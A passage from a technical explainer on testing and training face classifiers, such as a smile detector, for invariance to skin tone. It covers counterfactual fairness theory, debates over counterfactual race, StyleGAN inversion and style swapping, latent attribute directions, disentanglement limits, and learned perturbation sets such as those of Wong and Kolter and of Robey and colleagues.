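| Share of smiles that it misses | 10% | 40% |

The detector has no false alarms, so its overall error is 6% for light-skinned people and 16% for dark-skinned people. It fails both common standards of group fairness, demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive answers across groups, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label.

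Veitch and colleagues proved, however, that counterfactual invariance does imply one of these standards under certain causal assumptions. If the label causes the input, invariance implies equalized odds. If the input causes the label, and the examples were not selected based on both label and attribute, it implies demographic parity.

For smiles, the label causes the picture, so the theorem would guarantee equalized odds if, among people with the same label, the features unaffected by skin tone were distributed the same way at every tone. That condition fails in the example because the light-skinned smiles show teeth more often. In a real collection, this could happen if the light-skinned faces came mostly from celebrity events and the dark-skinned ones from identity photographs. Skin tone wouldn't cause the difference in smiles, so an edit that changed only skin tone wouldn't reveal it.

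The standard that follows from the theorem also depends on what the label means. If "smiling" means what the person was doing, the smile is a cause of the picture, but if it means what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, the picture is a cause of the label. Veitch and colleagues use these standards to train classifiers without edited examples, by penalising differences between groups in the distribution of outputs. They warn that enforcing the standard for the wrong causal structure may fail to produce invariance or discard useful information. Even the right standard is only a necessary condition for invariance, because it compares groups and invariance concerns individual inputs.

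### Can race be changed while everything else stays fixed?

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject comparisons between a person and an otherwise identical person of another race or sex. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this objection to causal models of fairness, which assume that a researcher can change one causal link without changing the others (modularity).

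Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, which lets an analyst change the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the supposed effects of sex, perhaps including what people study, are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, and that sex therefore can't be varied separately from them.

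*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same worry with a job application. If a researcher changes the applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and the degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree no longer have the same social meaning.

Many social scientists have tried to avoid the problem by studying the perception of race instead of race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2024 that this does not help. A prosecutor who perceives an arrested person as Black may, in the same act, form beliefs about that person's income or criminal record, and researchers then have to decide which of those beliefs belong to the perception of race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann concludes that detecting discrimination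 requires an account of the social meanings that make up a category and a moral theory of fair treatment.

If an edit to a generated face darkens the skin but leaves the hair, features and clothing unchanged, the edited face may look like the same person with a tan or in poor light, rather than a person of another race. Results from such edits should therefore be described as effects of skin tone, since the experiment can't support the broader claim that they are effects of race.

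The strongest reply, from Weinberger (2023) in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts this limit and defends the narrower claim. Weinberger points out that many experiments on discrimination never change anyone's race. In a 2004 study, researchers changed a signal of race by randomly assigning names to the résumés they sent employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Weinberger argues that such tests make sense even if race is socially constructed, although deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement.

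The reply is even stronger for a classifier than for an employer. An employer sees a given application under only one name, so researchers can't observe how that employer would have responded to the other name and have to infer the name's effect from averages over many employers. A fixed neural network can process both versions of a photograph, so researchers can compare its two outputs directly. Testing whether a smile detector reacts to darker pixels on the skin therefore requires no theory of race, but it does require an edit that leaves the mouth unchanged.

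The remaining dispute is about which changes to make. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of more detailed features, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. A change of race is then always a change in some of those features, and the researcher has to state which ones. They agree that defending this choice still takes moral judgement.

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows that the choice of which traits may vary with race can change a study's finding. Leavitt defines a family of effects, ranging from one where all other traits have the same distribution for both races to one where they differ between the races as they do in society. Both are well-defined causal effects, and one randomised experiment can estimate either. When he reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters, he found no preference for Hispanic candidates with other traits held equal, but a clear preference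 when those traits varied with ethnicity.

The smile detector that relies on visible teeth behaves similarly. Changing skin tone alone does not affect it, but it detects 90% of the smiles typical of one group and 60% of those typical of the other. To remove that gap, its developers could add an edit to the perturbation set that changes a smile with teeth showing into a closed-mouth smile. The correct label stays the same, so training on that edit would penalise the detector for missing closed-mouth smiles.

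## Changing an attribute through a generator's latent code

AdvMix needs a generator whose latent code splits into a part z∥ that may affect the label and a part z⊥ that does not. Gowal and colleagues used StyleGAN rather than training a generator for this purpose. StyleGAN's code splits by level of detail instead of by attribute, and they assumed that the finest levels do not affect whether a person is smiling.

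### StyleGAN's two stages

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, built StyleGAN from two networks. The mapping network has eight layers and turns 512 random numbers into 512 others. The synthesis network builds the picture, starting from a small block of learned numbers that is the same for every face. It has 18 layers, two at each resolution, with the resolution doubling from 4×4 to 1024×1024. The mapped numbers enter separately at each layer and determine everything that distinguishes one face from another, except for the placement of details such as single hairs and skin pores, which comes from random noise.

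At each layer they set a "style". The half-finished picture consists of many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where some pattern occurs. The layer adjusts every value in a map like this:

new value = scale × (old value − mean) / standard deviation + bias

The mean and standard deviation are those of the whole map, and the style supplies the scale and the bias. If a map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the style sets a scale of 3 and a bias of 1, then a value of 6 is first normalized to (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 and then becomes 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. The subtraction and division remove the map's previous scale and bias, so each style controls only one layer before the next style replaces it. This is why changing the styles of a few layers tends to change only some aspects of the picture.

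Karras and colleagues showed which aspects by copying the styles of some layers from one face, B, into another:

| Layers copied from B | Resolutions | What the result takes from B |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 4 to 8 | Pose, general hairstyle, face shape, eyeglasses |
| Next 4 | 16 to 32 | Smaller facial features, hairstyle, eyes open or closed |
| Last 10 | 64 to 1024 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

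A smile would presumably belong to the first two groups, but the table describes example pictures and nobody measured expressions for it.

Mixtures like these look natural partly because StyleGAN was trained to produce them. For 90% of its training images, the network received two random codes and switched from one to the other at a random layer. Karras and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet inception distance, which is how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). Mixing two codes raised the distance from 4.42 to 8.22 in a network trained without mixing, but only from 4.40 to 5.11 in the network trained with it.

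In ordinary generation, all 18 layers of the generator receive the same 512 numbers, as *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) explains. For editing, each layer can receive its own 512 numbers, so the code becomes a grid of 18 rows with 9,216 numbers in total. This grid is z in AdvMix. Its upper rows, for the coarse layers, are z∥, and its lower rows, for the fine layers, are z⊥.

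### Finding the code of a real photograph

StyleGAN turns codes into pictures but has no network that does the reverse. To make variants of a real photograph x, AdvMix first has to find a code z for which dec(z) looks like x, a step known as inversion. Gowal and colleagues treat it as an optimisation problem for each photograph:

1. Set z to the average of many mapped random codes. For the model trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr, the average code produces a sort of average face.
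2. Generate dec(z) and compare it with the photograph, first pixel by pixel and then through VGG-16, an image classifier. The second comparison, the perceptual loss, uses the activations at three of VGG-16's inner layers.
3. Draw a random code, pass it through the mapping network, and put the result into the fine rows of z. Generate this mixed picture and compare it with the photograph too, through VGG-16 only.
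4. Add up the differences and move z a small step in the direction that reduces the total.

The published code repeats the last three steps 2,000 times, with larger moves for the first 1,500. The total is

loss(z) = ‖dec(z) − x‖² + Σ ‖Aᵢ(dec(z)) − Aᵢ(x)‖² + ⅕ Σ ‖Aᵢ(dec(z∥, r⊥)) − Aᵢ(x)‖²

where Aᵢ stands for the activations at one of the three VGG-16 layers, each sum runs over those layers, and r⊥ is the fine part of the random code. The perceptual loss helps because pixel differences are a poor guide to whether two faces match. Shifting a head of curly hair by one pixel changes thousands of values, while activations that respond to edges and textures change much less.

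The last term, the mixing loss, is needed because many different codes produce the same picture. In a simplified example, the upward curve of the mouth is c + f, where c comes from the coarse rows and f from the fine rows, and the smile in the photograph measures 1. The codes (c, f) = (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all reproduce this smile, so the first two terms of the loss cannot distinguish between them. But if the optimisation settles on (0, 1), the smile is encoded entirely in the fine rows, which AdvMix then replaces. Swapping in another face's f of 0 would produce an unsmiling face that still has the label "smiling".

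The mixing loss favours (1, 0). If the random values of f average zero and have variance v, the expected squared error of the mixed mouth is

(c − 1)² + v

which is smallest when c = 1. The v stays, whichever code the optimisation finds. So the mixing loss can pick out a code that survives a swap as well as possible, but it cannot repair the generator: if the fine rows really do move the mouth, a swap will still move it.

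Gowal and colleagues do not explain the weight of ⅕. A low weight makes sense because the mixed picture is supposed to differ in colour from the photograph, so the term can never reach zero.

### What inversion loses

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, judged that reconstructions from existing inversion methods were far from ideal, especially at high resolution. This is a concern for training when a faint smile disappears in the reconstruction, because the smile label is then wrong before any edit. AdvMix shrinks all its pictures to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying them, which hides errors in hair and skin texture but not a missing smile.

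Inversion by optimisation is also slow. CelebA has 202,599 photographs, so inverting them all at 2,000 rounds each takes about 405 million rounds, though this only has to be done once. Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder, a network that estimates the code in a single pass. Its training alternated between recovering the known codes of generated pictures and reproducing real photographs. They then adjusted the generator to fit the new photographs better, and used several codes for each picture because a single code often cannot capture all the details.

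A latent code that fits the photograph more closely is not always a better starting point for editing. During training, StyleGAN combined at most two codes in one picture, but inversion may give each of the 18 layers a different code. The resulting set of codes can match the photograph and still produce odd results when some of its rows are changed. The mixing loss addresses this problem.

### Swapping the fine layers

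With codes for two faces, A and B, the variant of A is

dec(zA∥, zB⊥)

A supplies the pose, the shape of the face and, if the assumption holds, the mouth, while B supplies the colours. The resulting picture keeps A's label. In AdvMix, B's fine rows normally come from a random code passed through the mapping network rather than from a photograph, and the search for a misclassified variant then adjusts them.

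The paper and its published code differ on where the fine rows begin. In the paper, the swapped styles in the CelebA experiment cover resolutions from 128 to 1024, which would be the last eight rows. The code keeps the first eight rows and replaces the other ten, which start at 64×64 because each resolution has two layers. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the results. Both ranges fall within what Karras and colleagues call fine, but the code also changes the two layers at 64×64, where a mouth can be 20 pixels wide, and this leaves more room for the expression to change.

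Neither version isolates skin tone. The swap replaces everything that the fine rows control, so the variant's skin, hair colour, eye colour, lighting and make-up may all change together. A style rescales a whole feature map by the same amount, so it works well for changing the lighting or overall colour. It can also make local changes, because rescaling a map that is active mainly on the lips will change little else.

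Changing these attributes together is not a problem when training a smile detector, because none of them should affect the answer. It is poorly suited to diagnosis, however, because when a variant flips the detector's output, we cannot tell from the swap alone whether the skin, the lipstick or the flash was responsible. The same is true of the four flipped faces in the DeepMind example.

### Moving along an attribute direction

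A narrower edit changes the code along one attribute direction, a vector a in latent space:

z(t) = z + t·a

Positive values of t increase the attribute and negative values reduce it. Peychev and colleagues describe two standard ways to compute a from labelled pictures. The first subtracts the average code of faces without the attribute from the average code of faces with it. The second trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code and uses the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.

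Either way, the direction can only be as good as the labels. CelebA has no measurement of skin tone, only a yes-or-no label for "pale skin", which is positive for 4.3% of the training faces. The resulting direction runs from the average of all other faces, whatever their skin tone, towards the faces that the annotators considered pale.

Peychev and colleagues edit faces with Glow instead of a GAN. Glow belongs to the normalizing flows, generators made entirely of steps that can run backwards. A simple reversible step splits the numbers into two halves, u and v, leaves u alone and adds to v an amount computed from u. Since u is still there afterwards, the same amount can be computed again and subtracted. An encoder E built this way has an exact inverse D, so

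D(E(x)) = x

for every photograph. The price is a code with as many numbers as the picture has pixel values.

With Glow, an edit of strength t = 0 returns the original photograph exactly, including details such as a faint smile. A GAN has no encoder, and a variational autoencoder, another common kind of generator, has one but does not reproduce its input exactly. However, exact inversion does not guarantee that an edit at t = 1 changes only skin tone. Peychev and colleagues checked by eye that their edited faces looked realistic, but a face can look realistic even if other attributes have changed too.

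### A tone edit that brings make-up with it

The trouble comes from correlations in the pictures used to compute the direction. Take an invented collection of 200 faces and a code with only two numbers, the first for skin tone (1 for light, −1 for dark) and the second for make-up (1 with, −1 without):

| | With make-up | Without make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 80 | 20 |
| Dark skin | 20 | 80 |

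The average code of the light-skinned faces is (1, 0.6), and that of the dark-skinned faces is (−1, −0.6). Their difference is

a = (1, 0.6) − (−1, −0.6) = (2, 1.2)

Subtracting a from a light-skinned face with make-up, (1, 1), gives (−1, −0.2), which makes the skin dark but also removes more than half of the make-up. If a classifier changes its answer, the change in make-up may be the reason. This entanglement comes from the direction a, not from the generator's code, which is perfectly disentangled here.

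Projection removes the unwanted part. Let m = (0, 1) be the direction for make-up. The corrected direction is

a′ = a − ((a·m) / (m·m)) m = (2, 1.2) − 1.2 × (0, 1) = (2, 0)

and subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), a dark-skinned face with its make-up intact.

The correction assumes that m contains no skin tone. In practice m has to come from the same 200 faces, and if it is also a difference of averages, it contains some skin tone too. The faces with make-up average (0.6, 1) and those without average (−0.6, −1), which gives a make-up direction of (1.2, 2). Projecting that out of a leaves roughly (0.94, −0.56). Darkening the skin along this direction adds make-up at the same rate that the uncorrected direction removed it.

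A linear classifier does better on these faces. Tone alone separates the light group from the dark one, so the boundary with the widest margin does not depend on make-up, and its normal is (1, 0). Peychev and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that the normal may be less affected by the correlation than the difference of averages. Without the 40 exceptions, every light-skinned face would wear make-up and no dark-skinned face would, so the normal would point diagonally, along (1, 1). Projection would not help, because the tone and make-up directions would be identical and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing.

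Even a good latent direction for make-up corrects only for make-up. Hair colour, age and lighting each need their own direction, and someone has to identify these attributes in advance. The method also assumes that moving along a straight line in latent space changes an attribute in the same way for every face.

### Correcting for the label

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, apply this kind of correction to the correlation between the protected attribute and the label, which matters most for training. For a smile detector, the edit should change skin tone without changing the smile. They use the altered codes to generate training pictures in which the protected attribute is balanced, and add these to the original collection. They don't need inversion because they start from generated faces.

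However, the generated faces have no labels. When *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reimplemented the method for comparison, it generated 10,000 faces with a GAN trained on CelebA, labelled them with a standard network, and fitted linear classifiers to find the directions. It then generated 160,000 pictures to reduce the dependence of 26 attributes on whether the person was male. The labelling network can introduce the same fault that the method is meant to remove. If it is more likely to label a face as smiling when the skin is light, as Amazon's and Microsoft's detectors were, the "smile" direction computed from its labels will include some skin tone.

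The choice of direction makes a large difference to the apparent behaviour of a classifier. Peychev and colleagues took smile detectors that had no training against attribute changes and counted the test photographs for which they could prove that the answer stays constant along an edit. These are averages over five runs:

| How the direction was computed | Pale skin | Youth | Blond hair | Heavy make-up |
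|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.6% | 38.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Normal of a linear classifier | 34.0% | 73.1% | 71.4% | 11.5% |
| Corrected as by Ramaswamy and colleagues | 89.0% | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.8% |

Most of the detectors' apparent sensitivity to pale skin may have come from other changes that the cruder directions also made, perhaps including changes to the smile. The edits also differ in length, and shorter edits tend to affect detectors less, but length does not explain everything. For youth, the edit along the difference of averages moves the code by up to 7.8 units and the edit along the normal by up to 10, yet the edit along the normal affected the detectors less.

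A third possibility is that the gentler directions change the attribute itself less. A move of 10 units along the normal might lighten the skin only slightly, and the percentages would look just as good. To test this, one would have to measure how much the skin tone changed in each edited picture, as well as measuring identity, expression and make-up. Peychev and colleagues also warn that the corrected edit may still change attributes other than the protected one.

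### Why unlabelled pictures cannot guarantee separation

Labels would matter less if a generator learned by itself to give each attribute its own part of the code, and StyleGAN partly does this. A conventional generator has to turn every random code into a plausible picture, with each combination of attributes as common as it is in the training data. Karras and colleagues give the example of training data with no long-haired men. The generator must not produce any, so the code has no region for them, and the directions for hair length and masculinity become curved as a result. StyleGAN's mapping network can undo much of this curvature because its output does not have to follow a fixed distribution.

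They measured the improvement by generating 200,000 faces, labelling them for 40 attributes with separately trained classifiers, and discarding the half about which the classifiers were least confident. They then tested how well a flat boundary in the latent space could predict each label. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and higher scores are worse. The conventional generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's mapped code scored 3.79.

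But this score does not measure whether two attributes have separate directions. In the invented collection where light skin and make-up always occur together, one flat boundary predicts both perfectly, and the score is 1. Karras and colleagues also found that training the generator to mix codes, which AdvMix depends on, worsened the score slightly, from 3.54 to 3.79, and made changes along a path between two codes less smooth.

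Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone can never guarantee the separation. A version of the argument with two attributes shows why. Let a generator take two independent, normally distributed numbers, z₁ for skin tone and z₂ for make-up, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

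The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and proceed like the first. It would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ by 1 would change both skin tone and make-up by 0.71. It would therefore be impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures, however many there were, which generator has the "right" code.

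The theorem applies to any code with two or more independent parts, and each such code has infinitely many of these entangled alternatives. Locatello and colleagues point out that a method may still find the attributes in practice if its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, happen to fit the structure of real data. Their proof shows that a method needs such assumptions.

Their experiments suggest that the usual assumptions were not enough. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images such as coloured shapes and toy cars, and scored how well each model separated the known attributes. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Two runs with the same method and setting could therefore score very differently,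 and without labels there was no reliable way to tell which was better. Settings that had worked on a different dataset, judged by a different score, did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 54.9% of trials.

A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that the scores sometimes differ on whether a representation is disentangled. The theorem's logic carries over to StyleGAN, but the percentages do not, because none of the collections contained photographs of faces and all the models were small variational autoencoders.

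StyleGAN's inductive bias is its division into resolutions, which explains why pose and colour end up in different rows. But this separates attributes by their scale in the picture, which is only loosely related to meaning. Skin tone and lighting both affect large areas of colour, so the architecture gives no reason to expect them in different rows. A person still has to decide which rows are irrelevant to a smile. The method of Wang and colleagues finds directions without labels by looking for the main patterns of variation among the codes, but a person still has to look at the edited pictures and say what each direction does.

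Inspecting edited images by eye can miss small changes, and for faces there is rarely a true counterpart to compare them with. CelebA, as Peychev and colleagues note, has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours. To test whether Glow's edits are accurate, they compared them with pictures from 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn objects that includes every combination of six known factors. The factor they varied was the object's orientation, which is much easier to change correctly than the skin tone of a face.

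## Learning an attribute change from example images

StyleGAN and Glow learn from individual photographs, so someone has to locate the attribute in the latent code after training. A generator can instead learn the change itself from images that show it. Such a generator takes a photograph x and a short code and returns an altered version of x. It receives the photograph directly, so it needs no inversion and is more likely to preserve details such as a faint smile.

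The example images can be matched pairs from before and after the change, or two separate groups that differ in the attribute. A third approach uses a model that has already learned from captioned images what a word such as "snowy" looks like.

### Matched pairs

Wong and Kolter train on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ shows the same scene as x after the change, for example under a different lamp. Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

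1. The encoder receives both pictures and produces a code z that describes how they differ.
2. The prior network receives only x and predicts which codes are plausible for it.
3. The decoder g receives z and x and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reproductions of x̃ and penalises codes that differ from the prior network's prediction. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each pair an arbitrary code, and a randomly drawn code would probably produce nonsense.

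The finished perturbation set needs only the prior network and the decoder:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here ‖z‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the code, measured from the centre of the prior network's prediction in units of its spread. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and take the largest ‖z‖, which was 28 for a collection of corrupted photographs and 17 for changes in lighting.

### Checking the set against real changes

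A set has what Wong and Kolter call the necessary subset property for a pair if it contains a picture close to the real x̃:

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ for some x′ in S(x)

The distance d can be the mean squared error, and δ is the tolerance. To test whether the decoder can come within δ of a given image, projected gradient descent is run on z to find the closest picture the decoder can make. Worst-case training depends on the decoder being able to do this.

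The second property, sufficient likelihood, requires real changes to be reasonably probable when z is random, which matters for random augmentation. The estimate averages the errors from five random codes per pair.

They also prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder has both properties. For the main step of the first proof, suppose the encoder's codes for a pair reproduce x̃ with an average squared error of 0.09, and a ball of codes holds 90% of their probability. At least one code in the ball then has an error of 0.1 or less, because if all had larger errors, the average would exceed 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The rest of the proof uses the training penalty to limit how far this ball can lie from the centre of the prior network's prediction, which gives a radius ε large enough to include the ball.

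The second theorem bounds the average error of randomly drawn codes, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the penalty. Wong and Kolter consider some gap desirable because a random draw should be able to produce lighting different from that in x̃.

Neither theorem limits how far the set extends beyond real changes. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero for almost every code but has one narrow spike. A triangular spike 100 high and 0.0002 wide has an area of 0.01, so the average error over random codes is below 0.01 even though the largest error is 100.

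The necessary subset test does not detect this fault either. A set containing every possible picture would pass with an error of zero, even though it would include the same face with a different expression. Wong and Kolter generally prefer an overly large set to an overly small one for studying attacks. But an overly large set may do more harm when training a smile detector, because it can include variants of a smiling face without the smile.

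### What training on the learned sets achieved

Wong and Kolter first used CIFAR-10 photographs with twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog, all at the highest severity. The closest picture in the learned set differed from the real corrupted photograph by an average error of 0.005. A randomly drawn picture had an error of 0.029, and the most distant one they could find had an error of 0.17.

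They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on unaltered photographs, on ordinary corrupted photographs, and against the worst code that a search found within a radius of ε = 10.2. That radius covers the codes of about three quarters of the corrupted photographs.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Worst case found, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 10.1% |
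| ℓ∞ pixel ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary corruption data | 90.6% | 87.7% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 55.6% |

(The paper's text gives the 17.8% as the result for a smaller radius, 3.9, but its table has 37.2% there.)

On ordinary corrupted photographs, searching for the worst case did no better than random sampling. The gain of almost three points over training on the corruption data came from the generator, which can blend corruptions and produce intermediate forms. The search helped only in the last column, where the test searches the same learned set used in training. Wong and Kolter say that classifiers trained against other kinds of change should be expected to do worse on this test.

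The second experiment used photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic.

| Training | Ordinary lighting changes | Worst case, ε = 7.35 | Worst case, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under varied light | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
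| Worst cases from the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

At the full radius of 17, worst-case training did 8.3 points better than training on the real photographs. But it did 3.5 points worse on ordinary lighting changes, and its advantage shrank to 1.4 points at a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the codes. At the full radius, some generated pictures also have dark shadows that hide objects, so part of the 8.3 points comes from pictures that may no longer show what the label describes. Someone who has real photographs of the change and isn't particularly concerned about worst cases would do better to train on the photographs directly.

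### No such pairs exist for skin tone

The same person can't be photographed with two natural skin tones, the way a room can be photographed under 25 lights with a camera on a tripod. The photograph needed as x̃, which is the counterfactual X(z′) in the definition of counterfactual invariance, therefore can't be taken. Without it, neither the necessary subset test nor the procedure for choosing ε can be used for skin tone, so someone has to decide how far the edit should go without a measured limit.

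The available substitutes all have problems. Photographs of the same person with and without a tan are real pairs, but they cover only a small part of the range of skin tones, and people may smile more in their summer photographs. Make-up can cover more of the range, but it also changes the skin's texture and shine. A computer-drawn face can have any skin tone with everything else fixed, but the test would then measure whether the set contains the drawing program's version of skin.

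It is easier to check whether an edit has wrongly changed the expression, because people can compare the edited face with the original and don't need a real photo of the same face with the new skin tone. That comparison would show whether the edited pictures still match their labels, but not whether the set includes realistic versions of every skin tone.

### Two unmatched groups of pictures

Robey and colleagues avoid the need for pairs by learning from two groups, such as street signs in sunshine (A) and street signs in snow (B). No sign has to appear in both groups, and the pictures need no labels. Their generator G(x, δ) should satisfy

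P_B = G#(P_A × P_Δ)

P_A and P_B are the distributions of pictures in the two groups, and P_Δ is a simple distribution of random codes δ. The symbol # denotes the distribution of G's outputs, so if G receives random sunny pictures and random codes, its outputs should have the same distribution as real snowy pictures. The code determines details that the sunny picture does not, such as the amount of snow.

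Robey and colleagues learn G with MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), which combines two autoencoders with two GANs. An encoder splits each picture into a content code and a nuisance code. To add snow, the decoder combines the content code of a sunny picture with a nuisance code for snow, and a discriminator compares the result with real snowy pictures. They found that two numbers were enough for the nuisance code of small digit pictures and used eight for larger pictures.

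Their street-sign data grade each kind of change from 0 (none) to 5 (a full blizzard, in the case of snow). They trained G on unlabelled pictures from levels 0 and 2. They then trained a classifier on labelled pictures from level 0, using one of their three training algorithms, which keeps the hardest of ten random draws. The comparison classifiers also received labelled pictures from level 2, which gave them an advantage. At level 5, which none of the networks had seen, the results were:

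| Change | Ordinary training | Pixel-ball training | Training with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The gains were smaller for images closer to the training data. At level 3, training with G reached 88.0% on snow, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training. A skin-tone generator might similarly help most with tones outside the range of the labelled photographs, but results from weather on street signs are weak evidence for that.

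G can also work on kinds of objects outside its training data. Robey and colleagues trained it on ten ImageNet classes and used it to train a classifier for fifty others. Accuracy on artificially brightened pictures rose from 26.9% to 53.0%, and on foggy ones from 8.7% to 24.6%. AugMix, a method that mixes standard image distortions, did better on fog, at 29.1%, but scored 0.56% on brightness. Guessing among fifty classes would give 2%, so something may have gone wrong with the brightness comparison.

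G helps less when it has learned the change from a different collection of images. Ordinary training gave 52.0% accuracy on snowy street signs. Training with random variants from a generator that had learned snow from ImageNet raised this to 62.2%, less than half the gain from a generator that had learned from the street signs themselves, which raised it to 74.5%. If the same is true of skin tone, a generator trained on celebrity portraits may help much less with ordinary phone photographs.

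Generators can be combined by feeding the output of one into another. Robey and colleagues did this with pictures of house numbers, using a generator that raises brightness and one that lowers contrast. Accuracy on pictures with both changes rose from 13.6% to 49.9%, although the classifier was not trained on any real pictures with both. Face detectors routinely process such combinations, since skin tone and lighting vary together in real photographs.

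### How much the generator's quality matters

Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of one generator, after 10 to 4,000 training steps, and trained classifiers with each. The classifiers learned from low-contrast pictures of house numbers and were tested on high-contrast ones. The 10-step generator produced only random noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one with ordinary training, which scored 55.9%. Accuracy improved as the generator was trained for longer. In their main experiment on the same task, the classifier that used the fully trained generator scored 74.3%.

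The comparison confirms that a generator has to produce recognisable pictures, but it doesn't test the fault that matters most for smiles, which is occasionally changing the expression. A generator with this fault is harder to spot than one that produces noise because its portraits would look good at every stage, and more training steps might not correct it. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

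### When the two groups smile at different rates

For skin tone, the condition on G can require a change in expression. Suppose group A contains 1,000 light-skinned faces, 600 of them smiling, and group B contains 1,000 dark-skinned faces, 400 of them smiling. A generator that darkens the skin without changing expressions produces 60% smiling faces, which violates the condition because only 40% of the faces in B are smiling. To satisfy the condition exactly, the generator has to remove at least 200 smiles, and the classifier would then train on those unsmiling faces labelled "smiling".

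Equal rates of smiling would remove this pressure, but the generator could still change expressions. If half of each group were smiling, a generator that turned every smile into a straight face and vice versa would still produce the right proportions. MUNIT makes such a swap less likely by separating content from nuisance, but nothing in unlabelled pictures specifies which of the two codes should contain the smile.

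A partial remedy is to train one generator on the smiling faces from both groups and another on the faces that are not smiling. Training then no longer rewards a change of expression. This needs smile labels, which the classifier's training requires anyway, but any bias in the labels would carry over to the generators. Robey and colleagues trained their generators without labels and suggest conditioning on class as future work. If make-up, age or camera quality also differ between the groups, separate generators will still change them along with the skin.

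This tendency could be useful for a dermatology classifier, because the rash's appearance has to change along with the skin tone. The two groups of patients would need to have equally severe disease, or the generator would change the severity too.

### Describing the change in words

A text-guided diffusion model needs no pairs or groups of example images for a new attribute, because it has already learned to connect words with pictures. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to change the colour or material of an object, or the weather or artistic style of a whole picture. The edited pictures are used to test segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class, so an edit has to leave all the outlines in place for the original labels to remain correct. Similarly, an edit to a picture for a smile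 detector has to leave the expression unchanged.

Their method, Gen4Seg, edits an object's appearance in five steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one attribute in the description. "A white horse on the grass" might become "a brown horse on the grass".
2. An inversion procedure runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the model can approximately recreate the photograph.
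3. From this noise, the model generates two pictures in parallel, one that recreates the photograph and one that follows the new description. During part of the process, it copies internal features from the first into the second to preserve the layout.
4. A mask marks the horse, and a correction at each stage concentrates the edit inside it.
5. ControlNet, an additional network, keeps the new picture in line with the outlines in the original labels.

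The fourth step addresses what Yin and colleagues call edits leakage, where changing the colour of an object also changes its surroundings. The model's cross-attention maps record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. Let s be the average share of this attention that goes to the edited word inside the mask. The correction reduces

L = (1 − s)²

L is 0.49 if "brown" receives 30% of the attention inside the mask, and 0.01 if it receives 90%. Adjusting the half-finished picture to lower L makes the word act mainly on the horse. The method then replaces everything outside the mask with the corresponding values from the original.

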